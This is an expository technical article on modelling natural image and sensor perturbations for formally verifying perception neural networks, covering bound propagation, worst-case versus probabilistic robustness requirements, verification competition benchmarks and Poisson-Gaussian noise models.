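# Modelling natural perturbations of images and sound for the verification of perception systems

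## Perception networks, image formation and verification

A perception network is a neural network that takes the output of a sensor, such as a camera image or a sound recording, and returns a description of what the sensor picked up, such as the object in the picture or the word spoken. Engineers train these networks on examples and then measure their accuracy on further examples of the same kind. Once a network is in use, conditions drift away from those examples as daylight fades, a lens fogs over or a microphone picks up the noise of a fan. A network that tested well may then start to fail on inputs that a person would still recognise easily. These changes are called natural perturbations, to distinguish them from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs to cause an error.

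Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network makes no mistake on any input in a set, usually an infinite one. To prove anything about a network's behaviour in fading daylight, someone must first describe fading daylight as a set of inputs. The proof applies to real fading daylight only as far as that description is accurate.

### Scores and the margin

Most verification work on images concerns classifiers. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score, or logit,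 for each class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains step by step. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier can ignore it and use the scores directly.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. Verifying a classifier on a set of images means showing that the margin is positive for every image in the set.

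*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies a prototype from Airbus that sorts grey-scale images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network is tiny by the standards of modern computer vision, with roughly 8,000 ReLUs. It labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

### From light to pixel values

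A pixel value is the end of a chain, and natural perturbations enter the chain at different links.

Light from the sun or a lamp falls on the scene, and each surface reflects part of it. Lighting changes occur at this stage. If the light on a patch of tarmac halves, so does the light that travels from it to the lens. In haze, droplets in the air scatter some of that light and add a glow. The lens then focuses the light onto the sensor. Blur occurs when poor focus spreads each point of the scene over several pixels, or when movement during the exposure smears it along a path. The sensor collects light at each pixel for a fraction of a second and turns it into electric charge. Most of the noise arises here, because photons arrive irregularly, heat frees stray electrons and the readout circuits add errors. Finally, the camera converts the charge into digital numbers, balances the colours, suppresses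 noise, brightens the dark tones and often compresses the file. Engineers may process the image further before the network receives it. At Airbus, for example, they shrank crops of 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32.

The order of these steps affects the final image. Lens blur smooths the scene but not the noise, which arises later. Noise suppression smooths both, after which the errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. Doubling the light doubles the charge on the sensor but rarely doubles the pixel value, because the camera converts charge to pixel values nonlinearly. A formula that acts directly on pixel values therefore stands in for an effect that occurred earlier in image formation.

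Elboher and colleagues draw a practical distinction along the same lines. Engineers can reduce a camera's own noise with filtering and with knowledge of the device, whereas weather, time of day and scenery vary without limit. (They list shot noise under the camera's electronics; in imaging the term usually refers to the irregular arrival of photons.)

### What a verifier decides

A verification query has three parts: a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must decide whether any input in the set leads to a forbidden output. For a classifier, the forbidden outputs are every answer except the correct one. If such an input exists, it is a counterexample and the query is satisfiable (SAT). If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the network has passed.

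A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a network that is safe on the set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as sound, and complete for ReLU networks. It also covers SobolBox, which samples the input set and whose developer describes its UNSAT (no counterexample) answers as unsound. The annual competition awards 10 points for a correct result, deducts 150 for an incorrect one and gives none for a timeout. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce the counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, though some verifiers can now output a certificate with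 the answer.

Failing to find a misclassified image does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an attacker may change each pixel of a handwritten eight by up to 0.1. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found only images that the network still classified as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two.

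Albarghouthi points out that a proof about real numbers may fail for the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs, so a tool must also account for rounding error to be sound.

### Bounds by hand

The workhorse of verification is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's outputs cannot exceed for a given set of inputs. A network small enough for pencil and paper is enough to show both how it works and where it goes wrong. Take a picture with two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and a network that distinguishes "edge" from "plain":

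- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- edge score = 2h₁ + 0.05
- plain score = h₂

The original picture is (0.6, 0.4) and its correct label is "edge". For this picture, h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0, so the edge score is 0.45, the plain score is 0, and the margin is 0.45. Each pixel may then vary by up to 0.1 in either direction.

Interval bound propagation keeps one interval for every quantity in the network. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre and a radius. A linear layer transforms the centres like an ordinary input and multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights, so uncertainties add up and never cancel. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

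| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0 | 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| h₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] |
| edge score | 0.45 | 0.4 | [0.05, 0.85] |
| plain score | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0, 0.2] |

The lowest edge score minus the highest plain score is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. This is negative, so the method neither proves anything nor finds a counterexample, and in fact no counterexample exists. The edge score is lowest only at the picture (0.5, 0.5), where the plain score is 0, and the plain score is highest only at (0.7, 0.5), where the edge score is 0.45. The calculation combines these two extremes, although no single picture produces both, because the intervals don't record which values occur together. The method takes only about as much computation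 as running the network twice, but on ordinary networks the bounds are often too loose to use. Gowal and colleagues got good results by training networks to produce tight intervals.

Linear bounds recover some of the lost precision by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the connection between neurons. In the example, x₁ − x₂ never falls below zero, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly. The input to h₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and on that interval the ReLU's graph lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1. Substituting both into the margin shows that it is at least 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.45, which has a minimum of −0.05 over the allowed pixels, at (0.5, 0.5). This improves on −0.15 but still falls short of a proof, and the remaining loss comes entirely from replacing the ReLU in h₂ with a straight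 line.

Branch and bound removes the bend by splitting the problem into two cases. If the input to h₂ is negative or zero, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.05. If the input is positive, the margin is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.05. Both expressions are at least 0.05 over the allowed pixels, so the margin is always positive. With many undecided ReLUs, the verifier keeps splitting, computing new bounds for each case and dropping the cases it has proved. The number of cases can double with each split, and the problem is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast every time. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with this kind of search, but the vision transformers its developers proposed as a benchmark have only two or three layers. A verifier can also split the input set instead of the neurons, which works well for a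 few inputs but is impractical for thousands.

### The pixel ball

In the worked example, every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. This set of images is the pixel ball of radius ε, or ℓ∞ ball. It suits verifiers because it is a box, which intervals describe exactly. Many papers call it "noise". Albarghouthi introduces robustness as stability when an image gets slightly brighter or darker, and then writes the condition as a pixel ball of radius 0.1.

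That ball contains a uniform brightness shift of 0.1, but also every other pattern of changes up to 0.1, including a faint checkerboard or a pattern computed to fool this particular network. For the Airbus classifier's 1,024 pixels, the brightness shifts form a single line segment through a box with 2¹⁰²⁴ corners. In the two-pixel example, the ball of radius 0.15 contains the picture (0.55, 0.55), which the network classifies as "plain" by 0.1 to 0.05. Under a uniform shift, however, x₁ − x₂ stays at 0.2, the edge score stays at 0.45, and the network is right for every shift below 0.225. The two pixels in the counterexample are also equal, so "plain" is arguably the correct answer, and verification over the ball treats a change of content as an error.

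Elboher and colleagues ran both kinds of query on the Airbus classifier. At size 0.1, on the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time, the verifier proved robustness to brightness shifts for 1,073 and found counterexamples for the other 24. For the pixel ball of the same size, it proved robustness for 14, found counterexamples for 829 and left 254 undecided. A proof took about 80 seconds on average for brightness and about 31 minutes for the ball. They conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness. That result was almost guaranteed, because the ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness counterexample of size 0.1. But the size of the gap shows that nearly all the failures in the ball come from patterns that no change in overall brightness could produce. These queries do not test whether a real sensor would ever produce such patterns.

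A proof over the ball is still a strong result because it covers every change of that size, including changes in brightness. But large natural changes fall outside the ball. A hard shadow can darken pixels by far more than 0.1, and a camera movement that shifts the image by one pixel can switch pixels between black and white along sharp outlines. Albarghouthi gives the example of a small bright dot on a black background. Only a ball of radius 1 can include it, and that ball also contains the all-black and all-white images.

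### Perturbation functions

The alternative is to describe the change itself. A perturbation function T(x; θ) changes a clean input x according to parameters θ. For brightness, θ is a single number that T adds to every pixel. For contrast, Elboher and colleagues fix a mean grey level μ and set T(x; θ) = μ + θ(x − μ), so that θ = 1 leaves the image unchanged, smaller values reduce the contrast and larger values increase it. The pixel ball can be written in the same form, with one parameter for each pixel.

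The parameter range is the set of values of θ that a requirement covers, such as all brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1. A worst-case requirement is met only if the network answers correctly for every θ in the range. An extra first layer can compute T, so that the verifier treats θ as the network's input and searches one dimension instead of a thousand. The verifier's bounds must keep track of θ through the network. In the two-pixel example, a verifier that turned the shift into separate intervals for x₁ and x₂ would get the same bound of −0.15 as for the pixel ball. If it carries θ through the subtraction, the shift cancels in x₁ − x₂, the edge score is exactly 0.45, and plain interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.25 without splitting.

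A range does not distinguish common values from rare ones, although a camera may encounter a shift of 0.02 every few minutes and a shift of 0.1 twice a year. The perturbation distribution, a probability distribution over θ, describes how often each value is likely to occur. A probabilistic requirement then sets a minimum probability of a correct answer. For noise, the distribution matters more than the range. Sensor noise may well change each pixel independently, as the pixel ball allows, but if every pixel is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that 1,024 of them match one particular pattern of ups and downs is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

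## Requirements for every perturbation and requirements with a probability

Suppose a classifier labels one image correctly at every brightness shift from −0.3 to 0.3, except those between 0.28 and 0.30. Whether it passes depends on the form of the requirement, and researchers use at least four forms. In the formulas below, f is the class the network returns, y is the correct class, Θ is the parameter range, D is a perturbation distribution on that range, and δ is the highest failure probability the engineers will accept.

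- Worst-case requirement: f(T(x; θ)) = y for every θ in Θ.
- Probabilistic requirement for one image: Pr[f(T(x; θ)) = y] ≥ 1 − δ, where θ is drawn from D.
- Averaged requirement: Pr[f(T(x; θ)) = y] ≥ 1 − δ, where θ is drawn from D and the image x, with its label y, is drawn from the images that the system will meet.
- Requirement over a set of distributions: Pr[f(T(x; θ)) = y] ≥ 1 − δ for every D in a given set.

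The classifier fails the worst-case requirement, because a shift of 0.29 is a counterexample. Under a uniform distribution, the bad interval takes up 0.02 of a range 0.6 wide, so the failure probability is 3.3%. Under a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at −0.3 and 0.3, the bad interval lies between 2.8 and 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability drops to about 0.12%. With δ set to 1%, the classifier therefore fails the probabilistic requirement under the uniform distribution but meets it under the normal one.

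| What the requirement covers | Highest failure probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift in the range | does not apply | No |
| The uniform distribution | 3.3% | No |
| The normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.12% | Yes |
| All such normal distributions with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.86% | Yes |
| The same set plus the uniform distribution | 3.3% | No |

Cutting off the normal distribution matters because 0.27% of shifts would otherwise fall outside the range, which is more than twice the failure probability inside it.

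A classifier can meet the averaged requirement even if it always fails on some images. If it misclassifies one image in a thousand at every brightness and never fails on the rest, its average failure probability is 0.1%, so it passes at δ = 1%. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists this average as total statistical robustness and distinguishes it from the probability for a single image.

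Definitions also differ over what counts as a correct answer. The formulas above use the true label. Zhao instead uses the network's own answer on the clean image, as does *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which gives sensor noise as one reason for wanting a worst-case guarantee. By that standard, a network that labels a vehicle an aircraft at every brightness counts as robust to brightness changes. The choice matters for the Airbus runway classifier, which mislabels about one in seven of its unperturbed test images.

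### Sets of distributions

The requirement over a set comes from *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), which states it more generally. Let p₀ be a distribution over inputs and φ(p₀) the resulting distribution of the network's outputs. A function ψ turns an output distribution into a single number, and the requirement is that ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in a set P₀. If ψ is the probability of a wrong answer minus δ, this becomes the last of the four formulas. The general version also covers networks that are themselves random, such as Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution.

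In one of their examples, noise perturbs an image unlike anything in the training data, which a network should classify with low confidence. They require the average softmax probability of every class to stay below a threshold. Because the exact noise distribution is usually unknown, they require this for a whole set of noise distributions.

The worst-case requirement is the special case in which the set contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single value of θ. One of these distributions always returns 0.29, and the brightness classifier fails under it with probability 1. If the set contains only one distribution, the requirement is the ordinary probabilistic one. An engineer who is unsure of the distribution can therefore enlarge the set step by step, which makes the requirement stricter until it is equivalent to the worst-case one.

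### Robustness distributions are something else

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use a similar term to describe how the tolerated ε varies between images. For each image they look for the critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably classifies the whole pixel ball correctly. They run a verifier at one radius after another, in a kind of binary search. The critical values for many images form the distribution. Each value rests on a worst-case proof, and the distribution does not describe how often any perturbation occurs. In the brightness example above, the image tolerates shifts up to 0.28 however often larger shifts occur.

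They propose these distributions as a replacement for robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a fixed ε. Someone has to choose that ε in advance, perhaps without knowing what is acceptable, and two networks with the same robust accuracy may differ greatly in how much further their images can be perturbed before being misclassified. The full distribution gives the robust accuracy at every ε.

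For 11 of 12 widely used classifiers of handwritten digits, a statistical test found the critical values consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Training and test images showed no significant difference. For most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, the critical values did not follow a log-normal distribution. On larger image sets, complete verification often required too much computation to locate the critical values precisely.

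### The case for accepting rare failures

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that engineers should replace worst-case requirements with probabilistic ones wherever no attacker is at work. Their argument has three premises:

1. The inputs to a network follow some real-world probability distribution, whether or not anyone knows it.
2. Without an attacker, only errors on inputs that are likely to occur matter in practice.
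3. A worst-case requirement gives an unlikely input as much weight as a likely one, which makes it too strong, and most practical networks would fail it.

They conclude that a network should only have to be robust with at least a stated probability. They add that worst-case requirements around selected images are also too weak, because they don't cover any other images and nobody has a principled way to choose the selected ones. Extending the requirement to every possible image would cover the rest, but checking it would be intractable.

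The third premise is more plausible for the pixel ball than for natural perturbations. Elboher and colleagues proved that the Airbus classifier was robust to brightness shifts on nearly every image, but they could prove robustness to every perturbation in a pixel ball of the same size on hardly any. When a perturbation has one parameter instead of a thousand, a worst-case requirement can be quite realistic, and a proof that the classifier meets it makes the argument about likelihood unnecessary.

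Mangal and colleagues' formal definition differs from all four forms above. They draw two inputs, x and x′, from the same distribution. If the inputs lie within a given distance of each other, the outputs must, with at least the stated probability, differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. This bounds how fast the output changes (a Lipschitz condition) and involves no correct label. An image close to the boundary between two classes can still change class when the condition holds. The distance requirement also suits photographs poorly, because two independently taken pictures are almost never that close. A perturbation function avoids this problem by producing the second image from the first. The 2019 paper sketches an algorithm for checking the definition but reports no experiments, so its claim that the property can be checked efficiently was still untested.

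#### Someone may choose θ

The perturbation distribution is irrelevant when an attacker controls the brightness, because the attacker picks 0.29 every time and the classifier always fails. This limits the scope of Mangal and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it, since they exclude attackers from the start. Zhao makes the same distinction, using worst-case robustness for security and probabilistic robustness for reliability and safety.

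The boundary is less clear for natural perturbations, since anyone can cause one deliberately, for example by pointing a lamp at a camera. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, note that a probabilistic requirement covers unsophisticated attackers, who try random noise. But it limits the probability of failure only for each attempt. If that probability is 0.12%, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

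#### The distribution may be unknown

Mangal and colleagues concede that this will probably be the common case. They suggest proving the property for some standard distribution, from which engineers can "still infer useful information about the neural network." The brightness example makes this suggestion look weak, because the uniform and the cut-off normal distribution are both standard choices, yet they give failure probabilities that differ by a factor of 28 for the same network and image.

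A better response is to use a set of distributions. Wang and colleagues define a network's robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over all distributions in the set. They prove that this value is at most the probability under any one of those distributions and at least the worst-case result. If the set contains every distribution on the range, including those concentrated on a single point, the value equals the worst-case result.

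They then measured all three on image classifiers. The figures below are for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over images that the network classified correctly before they were perturbed. To find a bad distribution, the researchers trained a mixture of seven normal distributions to cause as many errors as possible, letting the mixture depend on the image and its label.

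| Largest change to a pixel | Under a deliberate attack | Under the worst distribution found | Under uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 34.91% | 96.77% | 99.71% |
| 8/255 | 6.33% | 90.98% | 99.30% |
| 16/255 | 0.05% | 76.27% | 97.26% |

At the largest size, the network is almost always right under uniform noise but almost never under attack. Not knowing the distribution lowers the figure from 97% to 76%, at least for the distributions that the search considered.

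The true lowest value is lower than the search found. Noise that may depend on the image can do anything that independent noise can do, so its lowest value should be at least as low. Yet at 16/255 the search reached 73.25% with independent noise and only 84.17% with image-dependent noise, so it evidently missed worse distributions. Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it is more cautious than assuming uniform noise, but it isn't a lower bound for the whole set. A guarantee would need a proof that covers every distribution in the set, and Berrada and colleagues set out to compute one.

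#### Rare failures may be the costly ones

This objection is to the second premise, that an improbable error is acceptable. Under the normal distribution, the brightness classifier fails on 0.12% of images overall, but on about a quarter of those with shifts above 0.25. If such shifts occur when a low sun shines straight into the lens, people on the runway may be dazzled just when the classifier is least reliable.

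Engineers can respond by setting a separate δ for each condition, with a stricter limit where errors have more serious consequences. *The missing link* (2021) does this in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for perception in automated driving. It bounds the rate of dangerous misperceptions separately under each condition. The argument for probabilistic requirements still holds, but severity now matters as well as likelihood.

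The acceptable δ may also be far smaller than the 1% used above. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses driving data from German highways to relate perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle. The perception error rate had to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the vehicle to average a million hours between failures. An error rate of 0.12% is more than a hundred times that limit.

### A hundred frames of video

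All four requirements concern a single image, but most perception systems receive a stream of images. Suppose two classifiers each have a failure probability of 0.12% per frame. One is sensitive to brightness, which stays the same throughout a 100-frame clip, and the other is sensitive to sensor noise, which is redrawn in every frame. For simplicity, suppose also that the scene barely changes during the clip and that every scene has the same failure probability.

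With the brightness perturbation, 0.12% of clips are wrong in every frame and the rest contain no errors. With noise, about 11% of clips contain at least one wrong frame, but the chance that a clip contains five wrong frames in a row is below one in a trillion. At 30 frames a second, both classifiers get about 130 frames an hour wrong. The noise errors are single frames scattered over the hour, while the brightness errors come in one or two runs of more than three seconds each.

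Which classifier is worse depends on how the rest of the system uses the outputs. If a single false detection of a person triggers the emergency brake, the noise-sensitive classifier is more dangerous. If the system takes a majority vote over ten frames, the vote will correct almost every noise error but none of the brightness errors.

Work on automated driving suggests that long runs of errors are often the main hazard. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests in which an automated vehicle followed another one. The share of tests without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. Even with a low detection probability, the vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. *The missing link* describes how a system that repeatedly misjudges the position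 of an oncoming vehicle at a junction may estimate its speed wrongly and turn left in front of it. The paper's safety case therefore includes a formula that converts the probabilities of errors in single frames into the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula can change with the conditions, because they affect how errors cluster.

Errors can cluster even when the noise is drawn anew for every frame. If the 0.12% is an average over scenes, it might come from about one scene in 800 that fails under almost any noise. A camera that stays pointed at that scene will produce a long run of errors, just as it would under bad lighting. To rule this out, engineers need to apply the probabilistic requirement to each image, because such a scene would not violate a requirement on the average.

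Applying the requirement to the whole clip solves this problem. Let x be the sequence, let θ contain one brightness shift and a hundred separate draws of noise, and define failure as whatever endangers the system, such as five wrong frames in a row. The four forms of the requirement still apply unchanged. Zhao chooses the unit for whole systems in the same way, using the probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, and the number of failures per unit of time for equipment that runs continuously, such as flight control. Mangal and colleagues' argument supports accepting rare failures in either unit, but a small failure probability per frame is not enough to establish either figure.

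### What the 2026 competition tests

Verification tools have developed almost entirely around the worst-case form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and one time limit. All 30 benchmarks use the worst-case requirement rather than any of the three forms with a probability, because the rules frame every query as a search for a counterexample.

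Some of the descriptions mention randomness, but the corresponding requirements contain no probabilities. The specifications for an object detector, for example, refer to "any bounded random perturbations," and the verifier must still show that no perturbation within the bounds violates the requirement. In another benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four noise values that control the surroundings, and produces images of a vehicle ahead. The specification limits the noise values to small ranges but gives no distribution over them.

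Two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, also include methods that provide only probabilistic guarantees, but the scoring has no category for such results. A tool that correctly established a failure probability of 0.12% for the brightness classifier would receive no points for it, because the correct answer to the query is that a counterexample exists.

Natural perturbations are rare as well. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the benchmarks in detail. Eight of these, with 975 instances, concern small changes to the pixels of images. Only two consist entirely of natural changes to images, with 172 instances between them:

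- dist_shift contains 72 queries about handwritten digits that a generative network has slanted. The range is a ball in that network's internal description of the change.
- metaroom contains 100 queries about indoor objects seen from a slightly moved or rotated camera. The ranges are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

A third benchmark, relusplitter, reuses older queries from four sources. One source concerns bias fields, smooth patterns that brighten or darken an image unevenly.

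In metaroom, the verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the camera's movement, not the perturbation function. The benchmark's designers computed these limits in advance. A proof for the resulting box still covers the camera's movement, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that no single camera position could produce. Separate intervals gave loose bounds in the two-pixel network for the same reason.

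## Sensor noise

Two photographs of a still scene, taken a second apart with the same settings, differ slightly across the whole image. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, photographed a pair of bananas 30 times with a Samsung phone sensor. The average of the 30 pictures is an estimate of the clean image, and subtracting it from a single picture leaves the noise. Engineers can therefore measure the perturbation distribution for sensor noise with a tripod and a still scene, which is rarely possible for weather or lighting.

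### Where the noise comes from

- Shot noise comes from the irregular arrival of photons. The number that a pixel detects during an exposure follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that detects 10,000 photons on average typically varies by about 100 between exposures.
- Thermal noise comes from the electrons that heat frees, even in total darkness. Their number fluctuates too. Astronomers cool their sensors to reduce it, but this isn't practical in a phone.
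- Read noise arises when the circuit turns charge into voltage and amplifies it. It does not depend on the light, and engineers usually model it as a normal distribution with mean zero. On some sensors, all the pixels in a row share part of the error, which leaves faint horizontal bands.
- Fixed patterns are lasting differences between pixels, some of which respond more strongly to light or leak more charge than their neighbours.
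- Quantisation noise is the rounding error from storing each value as a whole number. Its variance is one twelfth of the squared step size. For the Samsung sensor, which stores 10 bits per pixel, that is a standard deviation of 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging repeated photographs does not remove fixed-pattern noise, so it remains part of the clean image in the banana experiment. In a video, the errors it causes tend to persist over many consecutive frames, like those from a constant brightness shift. The pattern varies randomly between vehicles in a fleet but stays the same within each vehicle.

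### The Poisson–Gaussian model

The variance of shot noise is proportional to the light, and the variance of read noise is constant, so their sum has variance a·x + b at a pixel whose clean value is x. The standard source for this Poisson–Gaussian model is *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data* (Foi, Trimeche and colleagues, 2008), which gives a method for estimating a and b from one raw image. The method smooths the image, groups pixels of similar brightness, computes the mean and variance of each group, and fits the variance curve to these pairs by maximum likelihood.

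When x is a number of electrons, a is 1 and b is the square of the read noise. With read noise of 5 electrons, the model gives the following values:

| Electrons in the pixel | Shot noise | Total noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The brightest pixel has the most noise in electrons but the least relative to its signal. Read noise is a small part of the total noise in the first row and most of it in the last.

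For the Samsung sensor at ISO 1250, a fairly high sensitivity setting, Azzari and colleagues estimated a = 0.004315 and b = 0.000058 from a single image, on a scale from 0 to 1. With these values, the model predicts a variance of 0.00135 at a pixel value of 0.3, close to the 0.0014 measured from the 30 repeated pictures. At 0.7 it predicts 0.0031, against a measured 0.0029. At 0.95 it overestimates the variance, predicting 0.0042 against a measured 0.0024, because the sensor cannot record anything above 1 and cuts off the upper part of the noise.

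The perturbation function for this model is T(x; θ)ᵢ = xᵢ + θᵢ√(a·xᵢ + b), where i numbers the pixels and each θᵢ is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. It approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal one, which is fairly accurate once the mean count reaches about 5. The values of a and b change with the camera's sensitivity setting, so a requirement for a camera that adjusts its sensitivity automatically has to cover a set of distributions, one for each setting.

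Models calibrated to a particular camera separate more sources of noise. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) includes shot noise, fixed patterns, fluctuations in the thermal current, row noise, noise from the amplifier in each pixel, and quantisation. The calibration uses pictures of an evenly lit white surface, dark frames taken without light, and bias frames, which have almost no exposure time and so mainly record noise from the readout circuit. It works pixel by pixel because a single variance for the whole sensor misses differences between pixels that become visible in low light. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) includes only shot, read, row and quantisation noise, and describes three common versions of the model, which include the first two, the first three, or all four of these sources.

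### What fixed-variance noise gets wrong

A common shortcut is to add independent normal noise with the same standard deviation σ to every pixel. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent errors is approximately normal. Azzari and colleagues object that the theorem supports only the choice of a normal distribution, and not the assumptions that the noise has the same variance at every pixel and is independent between pixels.

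The error is largest in dim scenes. Suppose a camera photographs a scene at dusk, with a hundredth of the daylight, and amplifies the image until it looks as bright as it would by day. A pixel that held 10,000 electrons by day now holds 100, and its noise rises from 1% of the signal to 11%. A value of σ measured at noon is therefore eleven times too small. Noise also brightens shadows, because the camera replaces negative values with zero. A perfectly black pixel whose noise has standard deviation σ averages 0.4σ.

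*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) avoids these errors when testing how well detectors find people in low light. It converts the raw pixel values of real photographs into electrons, thins out the photons and converts the result back, so the darkened image has the noise the sensor model predicts for that amount of light.

Networks usually receive finished images, and every processing step changes the noise. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring these changes by adding noise to finished images. Gamma correction, for example, brightens dark tones by raising each value to a power such as 1/2.2. In a sensor that saturates at 10,000 electrons and has read noise of 5 electrons, the noise before correction, as a fraction of the maximum value, is 0.0071 in a pixel with 5,000 electrons and 0.0011 in one with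 100. The correction curve is steep near black and shallow near white, so after correction the noise is about 0.0047 in the brighter pixel and 0.0063 in the darker one. The two values now differ by about a third instead of a factor of six, so in this respect adding equal noise to every pixel is more accurate after correction than before it.

Processing the raw image has a larger effect on the independence of noise between pixels. Azzari and colleagues found practically no correlation between pixels in the Samsung sensor's raw noise, and only mild striping in that of a second sensor, a Foveon. Most colour cameras record only one colour at each pixel, and demosaicing fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. If it sets a missing value to the average of two neighbours, the error in that value has a correlation of 0.71 with the error in each neighbour. Denoising averages over larger areas,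 which turns fine grain into faint blotches. JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of patterns that extend across the block and rounds the strength of each pattern, so its errors also extend across the block.

### Random noise and the pixel ball

A two-class linear classifier shows how much random noise differs from the pixel ball, which is often also called noise. Let the margin be w·x + c, with one weight for each pixel value, and let it equal m > 0 on the clean image. Noise η changes the margin by w·η = Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ.

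If the ηᵢ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then w·η is also normal, with mean zero and variance σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …) = σ²‖w‖₂². The classifier fails when w·η falls below −m, which happens with probability

Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

In the pixel ball of radius ε, the worst choice lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The margin then drops by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁, so the classifier is safe as long as

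ε < m / ‖w‖₁.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight is 1 or −1 and that m = 10. Then ‖w‖₁ = 3,072 and the worst-case limit is 0.0033, less than one step of an 8-bit image. But ‖w‖₂ is only √3,072, or about 55.4, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0485 causes an error once in 10,000 draws. The Samsung sensor's noise at mid-grey is about as strong, with σ = 0.047.

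The gap also appears with uniform noise, so it does not come from the shape of the normal distribution. If each pixel value changes by a uniformly random amount between −0.084 and 0.084, the failure probability is again about 1 in 10,000, even though the ball of all such changes is 26 times too large to verify.

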